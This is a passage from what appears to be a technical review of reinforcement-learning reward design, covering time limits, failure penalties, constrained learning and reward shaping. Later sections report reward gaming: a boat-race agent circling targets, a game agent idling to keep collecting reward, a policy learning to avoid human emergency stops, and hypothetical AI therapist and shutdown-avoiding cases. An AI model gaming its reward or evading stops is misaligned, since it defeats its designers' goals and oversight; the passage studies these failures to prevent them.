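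The arithmetic explains the behaviour of the agent that couldn't see the time. A cell beside the larger goal has a value of 50 − 1 = 49. From cells further away, one move in three is the last before the time limit, so the algorithm counts the value of the next cell only two times in three. This makes the value two steps from the goal −1 + ⅔ × 0.99 × 49 ≈ 31.3. The value drops to 19.7 at three steps and 12.0 at four. An agent beside the smaller goal, where the value is 19, has no reason to walk four steps to the larger one. The false endings have the same effect as lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.66.

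When the time limit is part of the task, an agent can exploit it. In another of the paper's examples, the agent can stay put for a reward of 0 or jump into a trap, which gives a reward of 1 for the jump and −1 for every step afterwards. The best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump, because the episode ends before any penalties are given. An agent that can't observe the time can't learn this policy when episodes last more than one step, and the best it can do is never jump.

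Something similar happened with the simulated hopping robot, which the physics simulation resets if it falls. When it had a limit of 300 steps and could observe the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. This gained it extra distance, and the episode ended before the fall could count against it. This strategy, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish", is right for a 300-step task but bad for hopping any longer.

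For tasks without a natural time limit, they compared agents that did and didn't bootstrap at the cut-off. They trained hopping and walking robots in episodes of 300 steps and tested them for up to a million. The agents that bootstrapped did much better, even against standard agents trained in episodes of 1,000 steps. The gap was also large when a ball had to push a cube to one target after another, with 50 steps per training episode and 1,000 per test. Reda and colleagues later found clear gains from bootstrapping with a different learning algorithm, particularly for a four-legged robot and a running "half-cheetah". These characters often reach the time limit, so a standard algorithm makes the error more often.

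The error also damages *experience replay*, in which an algorithm stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly. The state an agent is in when time runs out depends on its policy at the time, so old records contain false endings in states that the current policy might pass through without stopping. In a grid task with a limit of 200 steps, Pardo and colleagues found that performance got much worse as the store grew. When they bootstrapped at the time limit, the size of the store made almost no difference.

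Methods that add up observed rewards instead of bootstrapping can reduce the error from cutting an episode off by running it past its nominal limit. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) calculates how far. If no reward is larger than r in size, the discounted rewards still left out after n extra steps total at most rγⁿ/(1 − γ). With r = 1 and γ = 0.99, guaranteeing an error below 1 takes 459 extra steps.

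### Termination and truncation in software

The maintainers of Gym deliberately broke existing programs when they replaced the single "done" flag with "terminated" and "truncated". The Farama Foundation explains that they had considered a special version of "done" that carried the extra information. Old code would have kept running but ignored that information, and nobody would have had a reason to fix it.

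They also considered returning a discount factor instead of the flag, with zero for a true ending. Google's TensorFlow Agents library does this, which is why its tutorial was the one that handled time limits correctly. They decided against it partly because Gym is meant to describe environments without assuming how they will be solved.

Even with two flags, an algorithm can bootstrap from the wrong state. Many programs run a large number of environments in parallel and restart each one as soon as its episode ends, so the observation returned with the "truncated" flag already belongs to the next episode. Bootstrapping from it would use the value of the new episode's first state instead of the value of the state where the agent stopped. *Jaxnasium* (2026), a newer library with the same two flags, therefore stores each episode's final observation separately.

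The programmer still has to decide which flag to set for each ending, and this can be hard for endings other than time limits. The Farama Foundation gives the example of a robot that leaves its permitted area. If the boundary is only a physical restriction of the laboratory and not part of the task, crossing it counts as truncation.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) shows how much can depend on whether a stop counts as termination or truncation. In its experiments, a human expert can press an emergency stop when a robot's policy goes wrong, and the policy then learns from the intervention while staying close to its earlier behaviour. In one version, the researchers counted the stop as termination and set the reward for interventions to zero. The policy still learned to avoid stops, because each one cut off all later rewards. It prioritised this over everything else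 and drifted away from its earlier behaviour, and its success rate collapsed. The researchers now record each stop as a truncation, so that the algorithm still counts the value of the state in which the expert stepped in.

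## How large a penalty for failure must be

Ending the episode at failure may not be enough to keep an agent from failing. The designer can then add a *terminal penalty*, a negative reward for reaching a failure state that ends the episode. The penalty is large enough if the best policy avoids failure whenever failure is avoidable.

In the corridor, the required penalty depends on the returns of the alternatives. With a reward of −5 per step, walking to the goal returns −10 and stepping into the pit returns −5 before the penalty, so any penalty above 5 makes the goal the better choice. An owner who wants the pit to rank below even endless wandering, which returns −100 at the original −1 per step, needs a penalty above 99.

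*Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2023) gives a rule of thumb for deterministic tasks, in which an action always has the same result. If every step carries the same penalty, dividing the penalty for a bad behaviour by the step penalty gives the number of extra steps the agent will take to avoid that behaviour. The paper uses this ratio to rank several kinds of bad behaviour. For example, if the step penalty is 0.1 and each penalty is 100 times the one before, the penalty would be 10 for crossing a bad region and 1,000 for crossing a worse one.

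### A bound based on the time to failure

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a sufficient penalty without needing to know the best policy. In their example, a car is approaching a pedestrian too fast to stop. It hasn't hit anyone yet, but no action can now prevent the collision. They call such a state irrecoverable and assume that failure always follows within a fixed number of steps. For the car, this is at most the time it takes to brake.

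They model failure as an absorbing state with a reward of −C on every step. All other rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and failure comes at most H steps after an unsafe action. The derivation compares two extreme cases:

- After an unsafe action, the agent can at best collect r_max for H steps and then −C forever, which is worth (r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ)/(1 − γ).
- After a safe action, the agent can avoid failure forever, and at worst collects r_min on every step, which is worth r_min/(1 − γ).

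Every safe action is better than every unsafe one if the second value is higher than the first, which means

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

This is the paper's Lemma 3.1, with one small correction. The count H starts at the unsafe action in the proof but at the state that follows in the paper's stated assumption, so a designer who uses that assumption should add one to H.

The table applies the bound to rewards between 0 and 1 and converts C into a single penalty of γC/(1 − γ) on the step into the failure state.

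| γ | H | C per step | Single penalty | Highest possible return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.11 | 10.5 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.65 | 65 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.87 | 17 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 193 | 1,737 | 10 |

With γ = 0.99, a penalty that arrives ten steps later keeps about 90% of its weight, so it only has to cancel the few rewards the agent can collect before failing. With γ = 0.9, a penalty that arrives 50 steps later keeps about 0.5% of its weight. The correction to H also matters more in this second case, raising C from 193 to 215.

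The bound is often far higher than necessary because it covers the case where a safe agent receives the lowest reward forever. In the corridor with −5 per step, rewards range from −5 to 5, since the step that reaches the goal gives 10 − 5. An agent that steps into the pit fails at once, so H is 1. The bound then requires C to exceed 5.1, which is equivalent to a single penalty of about 505, although any single penalty above 5 would be enough. Still, a designer can calculate the bound from a few rough figures. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the same kind of argument to set the penalty for unsafe driving.

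Thomas and colleagues built an algorithm around the bound. It learns a model of the environment, simulates ten steps ahead and recalculates C from the rewards seen so far. They tested it on four simulated robots, after removing survival bonuses that already discouraged three of them from falling. The algorithm earned at least as much reward as several safe learning methods that had no model, with far fewer failures. An otherwise identical algorithm with C = 0 learned about as fast but failed more often, so the improvement didn't come from the model alone.

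### Why short-sighted agents need larger penalties

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a related result for deterministic systems. The *viability kernel* is the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. If the agent always fails within some maximum time after leaving this set, there is a finite penalty above which every optimal policy is safe and earns at least as much as the best safe policy would have earned without the penalty. Raising the penalty further doesn't change which policies are best, because a safe policy never incurs it.

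The threshold grows with a factor of e^(T/τ), where T is the time to failure and τ is the agent's time horizon, defined by γ = e^(−1/τ). This factor equals 1/γᵀ, which also appears in Thomas and colleagues' bound. If the agent's horizon is much shorter than the time to failure, the penalty has to be exponentially larger to influence the decision that causes the failure.

In one example from Massiani and colleagues, a robot on a shelf receives a reward of −1 per second until it reaches the far end. If it drives off the near edge, it receives +1 per second while falling, then breaks when it lands. The reward deliberately favors falling, so the penalty has to correct for that. The table gives the penalty thresholds from their formula for a shelf that takes five seconds to cross.

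| Time horizon τ | Length of fall | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 1 s | 59 |
| 1 s | 1 s | 4.4 |
| 100 s | 1 s | 5.9 |
| 1 s | 5 s | 295 |

A very long horizon also raises the threshold a little, because the robot gives nearly full weight to the five seconds of losses on the shelf. The designer can avoid most of the problem by penalising the earliest sign of failure. If the run ended as soon as the robot left the edge, a penalty of 1 would be enough for a robot with a one-second horizon.

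The required penalty depends just as much on the rest of the reward function. In another example, a satellite has to reach a stable orbit without crashing or drifting out of radio range, with γ = 0.6. If it earns 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere, any penalty above zero makes the best policy safe. A more generous reward function gives 1 whenever the satellite is near the right distance, whatever its speed. A satellite moving too fast to be saved can then collect rewards as it passes through, and the required penalty rises to 111, although no policy can earn more than 2.5. If the reward function instead penalises high speeds and thruster use, the required penalty rises to 136, because the manoeuvres that save the satellite are also penalised.

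The proof assumes exact values and a policy that always takes the best action. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still works when a neural network estimates the values, since changing its estimate for one state can change its estimates for others. Many algorithms also reward the agent for keeping its actions somewhat random. For these, *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves that a large enough penalty can make unsafe behaviour as unlikely as the designer wants but can't rule it out.

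### When the agent can't rule out failure

In many environments, every course of action carries some risk. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension of their bound to this case, but it divides by qγᴴ − p, where p is the probability of failure at which an action counts as unsafe and q is the minimum chance that such an action fails within H steps. Because q can't be larger than p, as they note, the divisor is negative and the formula doesn't give a sufficient penalty.

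A task with three states shows what the penalty depends on instead. An agent has to get from a start to a goal past a pit, each step costs 1, and there is no discounting. A quick crossing takes one step and ends in the pit 10% of the time. With the careful method, each step has a 19% chance of reaching the goal, a 1% chance of a fall and an 80% chance of leaving the agent where it was. Crossing carefully therefore takes five steps on average and ends in the pit 5% of the time. With a penalty P, the expected returns are:

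- quick: −1 − 0.1P
- careful: −5 − 0.05P

The careful crossing is better only if the penalty P is above 80. The penalty has to exceed the reward lost by being careful, here 4, divided by the reduction in risk, here 0.05. If being careful reduced the risk only to 9%, the penalty would have to exceed 400.

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) study the smallest penalty that makes the best policy minimise the chance of failure, whatever the other rewards are. They call it the *Minmax penalty* and bound it using two properties of the environment. The *diameter* is the longest average time a policy can take to finish. The *controllability* is the smallest nonzero difference that a change of policy can make to the chance of failure. A penalty equal to the range of rewards times the diameter, divided by the controllability, is large enough. In the three-state task, rewards between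 −1 and 0 give 1 × 5/0.05 = 100. This is higher than 80 because it also covers the case in which the quick crossing has a reward of 0.

Calculating the Minmax penalty accurately is NP-hard, so it is probably impractical in large environments. In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) instead have the agent track the highest and lowest state values it has estimated so far and use the difference between them as the penalty. The designer has nothing to tune, and the method works with any learning algorithm that estimates values.

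The group's earlier experiments used similar estimates. In a grid with lava, the agent took a short route past the lava when its movements were reliable and a longer one when it often slipped. In a harder task, a simulated robot had to reach a goal among hazards. This robot failed much less often than robots trained with standard constraint methods, even though the researchers had set those methods to allow no violations. It also received less reward, because moving straight towards the goal was rewarded more.

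However, the shortcut doesn't always produce a large enough penalty. In the three-state task, the value of the start under the quick crossing is −1 − 0.1P and the value of the goal is 0, so the penalty settles where P = 1 + 0.1P, at about 1.1. Even if the agent always crossed carefully during training, the penalty would reach only about 5.3, far below the 80 needed. The method probably works better where the agent would lose a large part of its return by failing anyway.

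### Penalties that are too large

Even if every penalty above the threshold gives the same best policy, a very large one can slow learning. When Thomas and colleagues raised the penalty C, their robots failed less often but took longer to learn to earn rewards. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also report slower learning with large penalties. Massiani and colleagues warn of poor exploration and numerical problems, and expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice.

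Rare, large penalties make returns hard to estimate. If 1% of episodes end in a failure with a penalty of 1,000, the average penalty is 10 per episode. An estimate of that average from 100 episodes is typically wrong by about 10, so the agent can't tell whether a change in its policy has helped. *CSPO* (2026) notes that large penalties can also make policy updates noisier and policies too cautious.

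Random exploration makes the agent even more cautious. If an agent can only move left or right and acts at random one step in ten, it will step into a pit beside it about one time in twenty. With a penalty of 1,000, it then loses 50 on average for each step it takes next to the pit. Some algorithms include this loss in their value estimates, so the agent learns to avoid a route that would be safe once it stopped exploring. The two-legged walker that stood still when its survival bonus was too high may have had a similar problem.

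In some tasks, no simple penalty works well during training. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) tested several penalties for breaking safety limits. With no penalty, violations occurred in 82.8% of training steps. The best penalty weight, 0.1, reduced this only to 67.0%, and training didn't converge with weights above 1.

### Constraints and shortened horizons

A designer can set a limit on failures and let the algorithm find the penalty. In a constrained Markov decision process, each failure or violation is assigned a number called a cost, and the agent must maximise its return while keeping the expected total cost below the limit. Many algorithms multiply the cost by a weight and subtract the result from the reward. They raise the weight while the agent exceeds the limit and lower it when the agent stays below.

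A limit on the risk of failure is a more natural choice than a penalty when some risk is acceptable. In an example from Massiani and colleagues, the agent chooses between a safe action that earns nothing and a risky one that earns a reward and then leads to failure. The designer's limit allows the risky action 10% of the time. With a penalty below 10, the best policy always takes the risky action, and with a penalty above 10 it never does. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two actions is equally good, so the agent has no reason to prefer the one the designer wants. Even an algorithm that finds the right penalty can therefore end up with a policy that is too risky or too cautious.

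Constraint methods don't remove the conflict between safety and performance. *FAITH* (2026) points out that the two compete during training whether the algorithm uses a fixed penalty, adjusts a weight or alternates between improving the reward and reducing violations. When safety and performance require opposite changes to the policy, making the agent safer can undo progress on the task.

In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) make violations shorten the agent's horizon instead. At each step, the algorithm calculates a continuation probability α, which is 1 if there is no violation and falls towards 0 as violations get worse. It multiplies both the reward and the discount factor by α. The agent learns as if each violation might have ended the episode, although the simulation continues.

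The size of the penalty now depends on the agent's expected return. In the paper's main experiments, a violation of size 1 gives α = e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.82, which reduces an expected return of 100 by about 18 and an expected return of 10 by about 1.8. If the expected return were negative, a violation would increase it, for the same reason that an early ending can act as a reward, so the theory requires rewards of at least zero. Adding a positive constant to every reward strengthens the incentive to avoid violations, because the agent collects the constant only while it "survives".

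Milosevic and colleagues trained three simulated humanoids to walk within limits on speed, joint torque and impact with the ground, gradually increasing the effect of violations over the first 5 million training steps. The humanoids' gaits matched human walking about as well as those from a specialised method that adjusts its reward weights during training. On the most complex humanoid, which has 90 muscles, their method reached its best match after 21 million training steps, compared with 90 million for the specialised method, but the match was slightly worse (62.9% against 64.6%).

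The method is less suitable when the designer cares about the total number of violations. A few violations early in an episode can affect the agent's return more than many later ones, so agents with the same survival score can have very different totals. On a standard set of safety tasks, the method reduced violations substantially overall, but in one driving task, a version with fixed settings either exceeded the violation limit or earned very little reward. Milosevic and colleagues also note that the method discourages unsafe actions but can't guarantee that the agent avoids them.

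### Failures during training

No penalty is large enough to prevent an agent's first failures, because the agent learns about the penalty by failing. As Thomas and colleagues point out, an agent without a model of its environment has to fail at least a few times before it can learn to avoid failing. Their agent can predict some failures before they happen, but it starts with data from random actions and needs enough experience to make its model accurate. Failures in a simulation only waste time, but a real robot might break the first time it falls.

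Preventing these failures requires information from another source. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) describes methods that learn which states are safe from previously recorded data, and notes that the available demonstrations often limit these methods. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) trains agents only on the behaviour of a policy that never enters unsafe states. The agent never receives a penalty for failure, so its designer needs a safe policy before training starts.

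Another option is a *safety filter*, which checks each action and replaces unsafe ones. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, agents trained with a filter broke the safety limits in only 0.22% of training steps. The filter has to detect a dangerous action before the agent takes it, so the designer must already know a lot about how the system behaves.

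## Rewards for progress and the errors they introduce

An agent can't learn from a reward it has never received. If the only reward comes at the goal, every attempt that falls short has the same return, whether the agent almost got there or never set off. The agent first has to reach the goal by chance. An agent moving at random in the corridor reaches the goal one time in five, but it would succeed only one time in 21 if the goal were twenty steps away instead of four. After a success, the agent still has to work out which of its actions helped.

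*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) describes simulated robot arms that received a reward only after completing a task, such as pressing a button or opening a window. The runs that reached the goal by chance soon found the best policy, but many never reached it and scored zero throughout training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) still counts such *sparse* rewards among the central obstacles to efficient learning. The usual remedy is *reward shaping*, which adds rewards for progress towards the goal.

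### The bicycle that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It collected rewards on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

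The same thing happens in the corridor if the designer adds 3 to the reward for every step to the right. A step right then gives 2 and a step left still gives −1, so the agent gains about 1 each time it goes back and forth. Doing this for ever returns 50.8, while walking to the goal returns 17.6.

A bonus below about 2.24 would have been harmless, because walking to the goal would still have been the best course. Above that, the agent does better to walk to the cell beside the goal and go back and forth from there. A designer must know the whole environment to calculate this limit.

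### Rewards for differences in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that never changes the best policy, whatever the environment. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is usually a rough estimate of how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

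F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The proof adds up these bonuses along a path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels −γΦ(s₁) from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on. After N steps, only two terms are left:

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the path never ends, the first term shrinks to zero, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the path ends in a terminal state with a potential of zero, the first term is zero. In both cases the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. Similarly, the value of every action in a state s falls by Φ(s), so the best action in that state is still the best.

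In the corridor, suppose the four cells between the pit and the goal have potentials of 3, 6, 9 and 12, and the pit and the goal have zero. If the agent goes from the start to the second cell and back, the bonuses are:

- step right: 0.99 × 6 − 3 = 2.94
- step left: 0.99 × 3 − 6 = −3.03, or −3.00 after one step of discounting

The loop therefore loses about 0.06, but this doesn't penalise looping overall, because the loop also delays the remaining bonuses. From the start, those bonuses always total −3, and discounting over the two-step delay changes this to −2.94. Adding the loop's −0.06 gives −3, the same as without the loop.

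| Course | Original return | With +3 for each step right | With potential-based bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 5.8 | 17.6 | 2.8 |
| Pit | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Wandering | −100 | 50.8 | −103 |

Ng and colleagues also prove the converse, that any bonus without this form changes the best policy in some environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) shows that this remains true even if the designer already knows that certain moves are impossible. The proof assumes that wherever a state can lead to two different states, the designer can't rule out that the agent can choose between them. The paper compares the potential to potential energy in physics, where the energy needed for a journey depends only on its start and end.

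In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora gives another explanation of the result by showing that an agent that receives these bonuses makes the same updates as an agent without them whose initial value estimates are higher by Φ. The potential therefore acts as an initial guess of the values, which the agent corrects through experience.

The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. The best action in every state then has an expected shaped reward of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent only needs to look one step ahead. The designer rarely knows these values, but an estimate can still help. For a grid where each step gives a reward of -1 and moves succeed 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues divided the distance to the goal by 0.8, which is roughly the number of steps left, and used the negative of the result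 as the potential.

### Why the potential must be zero where an episode ends

The cancellation leaves γᴺΦ(s_N), and the agent's choices affect which state comes last. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. From a state with a potential of zero, one action leads to a reward of 0 and a terminal potential of 1,000, and the other leads to a reward of 100 and a terminal potential of 10. With the bonuses, the two actions return 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the outcome with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.99, the returns are 990 and 109.9. If both terminal potentials are zero, the returns are 0 and 100, which match the original rewards.

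Grześ had earlier suggested leaving out the bonus on the last step instead. That only moves the problem back one step, because the sum then ends with the potential of the second-last state, s. The last bonus has to be −Φ(s) to cancel that potential.

The correction for adding a constant to every reward follows the same rule. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding c to every reward is equivalent to giving every state a potential of c/(γ − 1). That potential is −200 for the shift from −1 to +1 in the corridor. Each ordinary step gains 2. If the terminal potential is zero, the last step gains 200, which is the shift of 2 plus the extra reward of 198 calculated earlier.

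Grześ also applies the rule to time limits, because his sum includes no rewards after the episode stops. But an algorithm that bootstraps at a time limit adds an estimate of the rewards that would have followed. That estimate is already lower by Φ(s_N), so the bonus should use the last state's ordinary potential. Setting the potential to zero would bring back an error of γΦ(s_N).

### Choosing the scale of a potential

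The theorem is about which policy is best, so a badly scaled potential can still make that policy slow to find. Müller and Kudenko (2025) showed that if all value estimates start at the same number, the estimate for an action rises after its first try only if the shaped reward is larger than (1 − γ) times that number. If the estimates start at zero, shaped rewards should therefore be positive for progress and for reaching the goal, and negative for everything else.

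The potentials of 3, 6, 9 and 12 fail this test. The step into the goal gives 9 − 12 = −3, so the agent's first success makes it less likely to repeat that step. Potentials of 2, 4, 6 and 8 work better, because the last step then gives 1 and the other steps to the right give a little over 0.9. Any increase per cell between about 1.04 and 2.25 would work.

If the goal were twenty steps away, no scale would work, because the potential would have to rise by more than 1 per cell to outweigh the penalty for each step, yet stay below 9 beside the goal. Müller and Kudenko suggest shifting the potential by a constant instead. In the corridor, subtracting 100 from the potential of every non-terminal state adds 1 to the reward for each ordinary step, which cancels the step penalty. But it also adds 100 to the reward for stepping into any terminal state, including the pit. Müller and Kudenko acknowledge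 this weakness and consider the shift less suitable for short episodes and for tasks where it matters which terminal state the agent reaches.

An agent's starting estimates affect how quickly it learns, even with a perfect potential. Müller and Kudenko used the true optimal values as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid. The agent learned quickly when its estimates started at zero, but when they started at 1 or −1, it hadn't settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps.

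Discounting also causes a problem when progress is slow. With γ = 0.99, an agent in a state with a potential of 12 receives a negative bonus unless it raises the potential by more than about 0.12 in one step. A robot that edges towards its target could receive a penalty for every movement.

### Potentials from a vision-language model

Müller and Kudenko's 2026 method builds the potential automatically. A vision-language model receives a short description of the goal and pairs of camera images, and chooses the image in each pair that is closer to the goal. A neural network learns to give the chosen images higher scores, and the method converts each score into a potential between 0 and 0.9, which is always below the reward of 1 for success.

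The models were small enough to run on one graphics card, and their choices were often wrong. Across seven tasks, accuracy ranged from 47.7% to 75.3%, compared with 49.5% for always choosing the first image. In four of the tasks, the model chose the second image at least 80% of the time.

The robots still learned faster than with the goal reward alone, though only slightly in the two tasks where the model did no better than chance. In the button-pressing task, where the model's accuracy was 59.4%, the method even outperformed a hand-designed reward that used the objects' exact positions. Müller and Kudenko also tested an existing method that adds the network's score directly to the reward. It did about as well in two tasks but interfered with learning a good policy in three others.

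In another test, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program whose accuracy they could set. Even when all the program's choices were wrong, the agents learned to open a door. At first these agents did worse than agents given only the goal reward, but later they did better. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the bonuses made exploration more efficient even though they were based on wrong choices. Some of the improvement in the main experiments may therefore have nothing to do with how accurate the model's choices were.

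The potential changes as the network learns. The bonuses still cancel if, on leaving a state, the agent gives back the same potential it received on entering, so the method recalculates the bonuses of all stored steps whenever it updates the network. Bahrpeyma considers it an open question how quickly such guidance can change without making learning unstable.

### Means rewarded as ends

Designers often reward a useful intermediate state directly, without subtracting anything when the agent leaves it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even a small reward of this kind can produce the worst possible policy.

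Their example has three states and never ends, and the aim is to maximise the average reward per step. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability, say 1%, and reaches a stepping stone with a reward of −1. It can stay there or move on to the goal, which has a large reward, say 100, and leads back to the common state. An agent that always moves on spends about 100 steps in the common state for every visit to the goal, so it averages (100 − 1)/102 ≈ 0.97 per step. An agent that stays on the stepping stone averages −1, the lowest average possible.

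Suppose the designer gives the stepping stone a reward of 5, a twentieth of the goal's, because it leads to the goal. Always moving on then averages (100 + 5)/102 ≈ 1.03, but staying on the stepping stone averages 5. So the policy that scores highest under the designer's reward scores lowest under the true reward. With these numbers, even a reward of 1 for the stepping stone would have this effect.

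Marklund and colleagues prove a general version for this environment, using a mixed reward that gives the true reward a weight of 1 − β and each state's value a weight of β. However small β is, the best policy under the mixed reward stays on the stepping stone forever if the goal's reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough. They expect similar trouble wherever an agent can rarely return to high-reward states but can easily remain in a state with high value and low reward.

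The stepping stone's value would have worked well as a potential. The agent would have received a bonus for arriving and lost it on leaving. Without discounting, staying would have earned no bonus, so the agent would still have lost 1 for each step it stayed.

Some trained agents have behaved much like the one in the example. In a boat race, an agent rewarded for hitting targets along the course learned to circle and hit the same ones repeatedly, without finishing the lap. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. One agent, trained on a reward function learned from people's feedback, stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. It could keep collecting the learned reward there, whereas completing the level would have ended the game.

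Marklund and colleagues add two hypothetical cases. An AI therapist might keep asking a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute and never move on to longer periods, because a cured patient would stop coming. A system meant to shut itself down might keep running to collect rewards for taking steps towards shutting down. They acknowledge that the theorem covers only the three-state example, and that real reward functions probably don't mix reward and value in such exact proportions.

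The mixture can arise even when the designer is careful, because people's choices also depend on what they expect to happen next. Someone who orders vegetables may enjoy them or may only want to be healthy. A person comparing two short clips might prefer the one that ends on the stepping stone because the goal comes next. The standard way of learning rewards from comparisons assumes that only the rewards within each clip affected the choice, so it gives the stepping stone a high reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the clips are single steps from the same state, and the data are unlimited and link all the states, the learned reward is exactly the value function plus a constant.

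Their paper leaves the remedy to future work, but two of its three authors had already proposed one in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) assume that a person judges a clip by its *bootstrapped return*, the sum of its rewards plus the value the person expects from its last state. Their algorithm uses a reward function and a separate value function to explain the person's choices. If two clips end in the same state, the expected value cancels and only the rewards can explain the preference.

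In computational tests, the method recovered the reward function even when the person's choices reflected false beliefs about the environment. But Marklund and colleagues warn in their later paper that separating reward and value perfectly may be too difficult, and a small remaining error would cause the same failure in an environment like theirs.

### Checking a reward before training

A designer can catch some of these errors by comparing the reward function with a person's judgement of a few example trajectories. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for this, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person ranks the trajectories, or at least some pairs of them, and the designer calculates each one's return under the proposed reward and discount factor. The coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree, and nobody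 needs to know the "true" reward. A follow-up paper, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), gives the formula as

σ = (P − Q)/√((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and Q the number they put in opposite orders. X counts the pairs that tie only under the reward function, and Y those that tie only in the person's ranking. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

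The table compares several reward functions for the corridor with the robot owner's likely ranking, which puts the goal first, wandering second and the pit last.

| Reward function | γ | Returns, highest first | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 per step, +10 at the goal | 0.99 | goal, pit, wandering | 0.33 |
| the same | 0.3 | pit, goal, wandering | −0.33 |
| the same, with +3 for each step right | 0.99 | wandering, goal, pit | 0.33 |
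| +10 at the goal, nothing else | 0.99 | goal, then pit and wandering tied | 0.82 |
| −1 per step, +10 at the goal, −100 in the pit | 0.99 | goal, wandering, pit | 1 |

The first and third reward functions have the same coefficient, although an agent trained on the first would walk to the goal and one trained on the third would wander forever. The coefficient gives every pair equal weight, so a designer should also check which pairs disagree. Potential-based bonuses don't affect the coefficient when all the trajectories begin in the same state, because they change every return by the same amount.

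Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 people who work with reinforcement learning. Participants chose between reward functions, either with or without the coefficient. With it, they were 41% more successful at choosing one that produced a good policy, and their mental workload was lower by a factor of 1.5. 82% of participants preferred having it. The improvements were statistically significant, but their size is uncertain because the study had so few participants.

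The score also depends on which trajectories the person ranks. If the trajectories are short clips, the ranking may reflect what the person expects to happen next, and a reward function that rewards means as if they were ends could score well. Ranking complete episodes avoids this. A designer who hasn't imagined a bicycle going in circles won't include that trajectory, so it would help to add trajectories from a partly trained agent.

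## Learning when failure and episode ends are not signalled

In the tasks so far, an agent could learn about failure from a penalty, the end of an episode, or both. Pole-balancing shows what happens when a designer removes these signals. Researchers have also trained agents without a penalty, score or end-of-episode signal, and some still learned to avoid failure.

### Four versions of pole-balancing

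The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* environment ends an episode when the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart reaches the edge of the display. By default, it gives a reward of +1 for every step, including the one on which the pole falls. An optional setting gives −1 for that step and 0 for all others. The table compares these two versions with two that give the agent less information, using γ = 0.99 and ignoring time limits.

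| Reward | After a fall | Return if the pole falls every 10 steps | Return if it falls every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 for falling, 0 otherwise | the episode ends | −0.91 | −0.37 |
| +1 for every step | the episode ends | 9.6 | 63.4 |
| 0 for every step | the episode ends | 0 | 0 |
| +1 for every step | values carry over to the next attempt | 100 | 100 |

With the penalty for falling, the agent learns to delay a fall only because discounting makes a later penalty smaller. Without discounting, the return is −1 whether the agent falls at step 10 or step 100. Only never falling gives a higher return, so an agent that can't yet avoid falling gains nothing by delaying it.

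The +1 version needs no penalty because a fall cuts off all later rewards. At γ = 0.99, an episode's return under the +1 version is 100 plus 99 times its return under the penalty version, so the two rank policies identically. But the +1 version also works without discounting, because longer episodes have larger total rewards.

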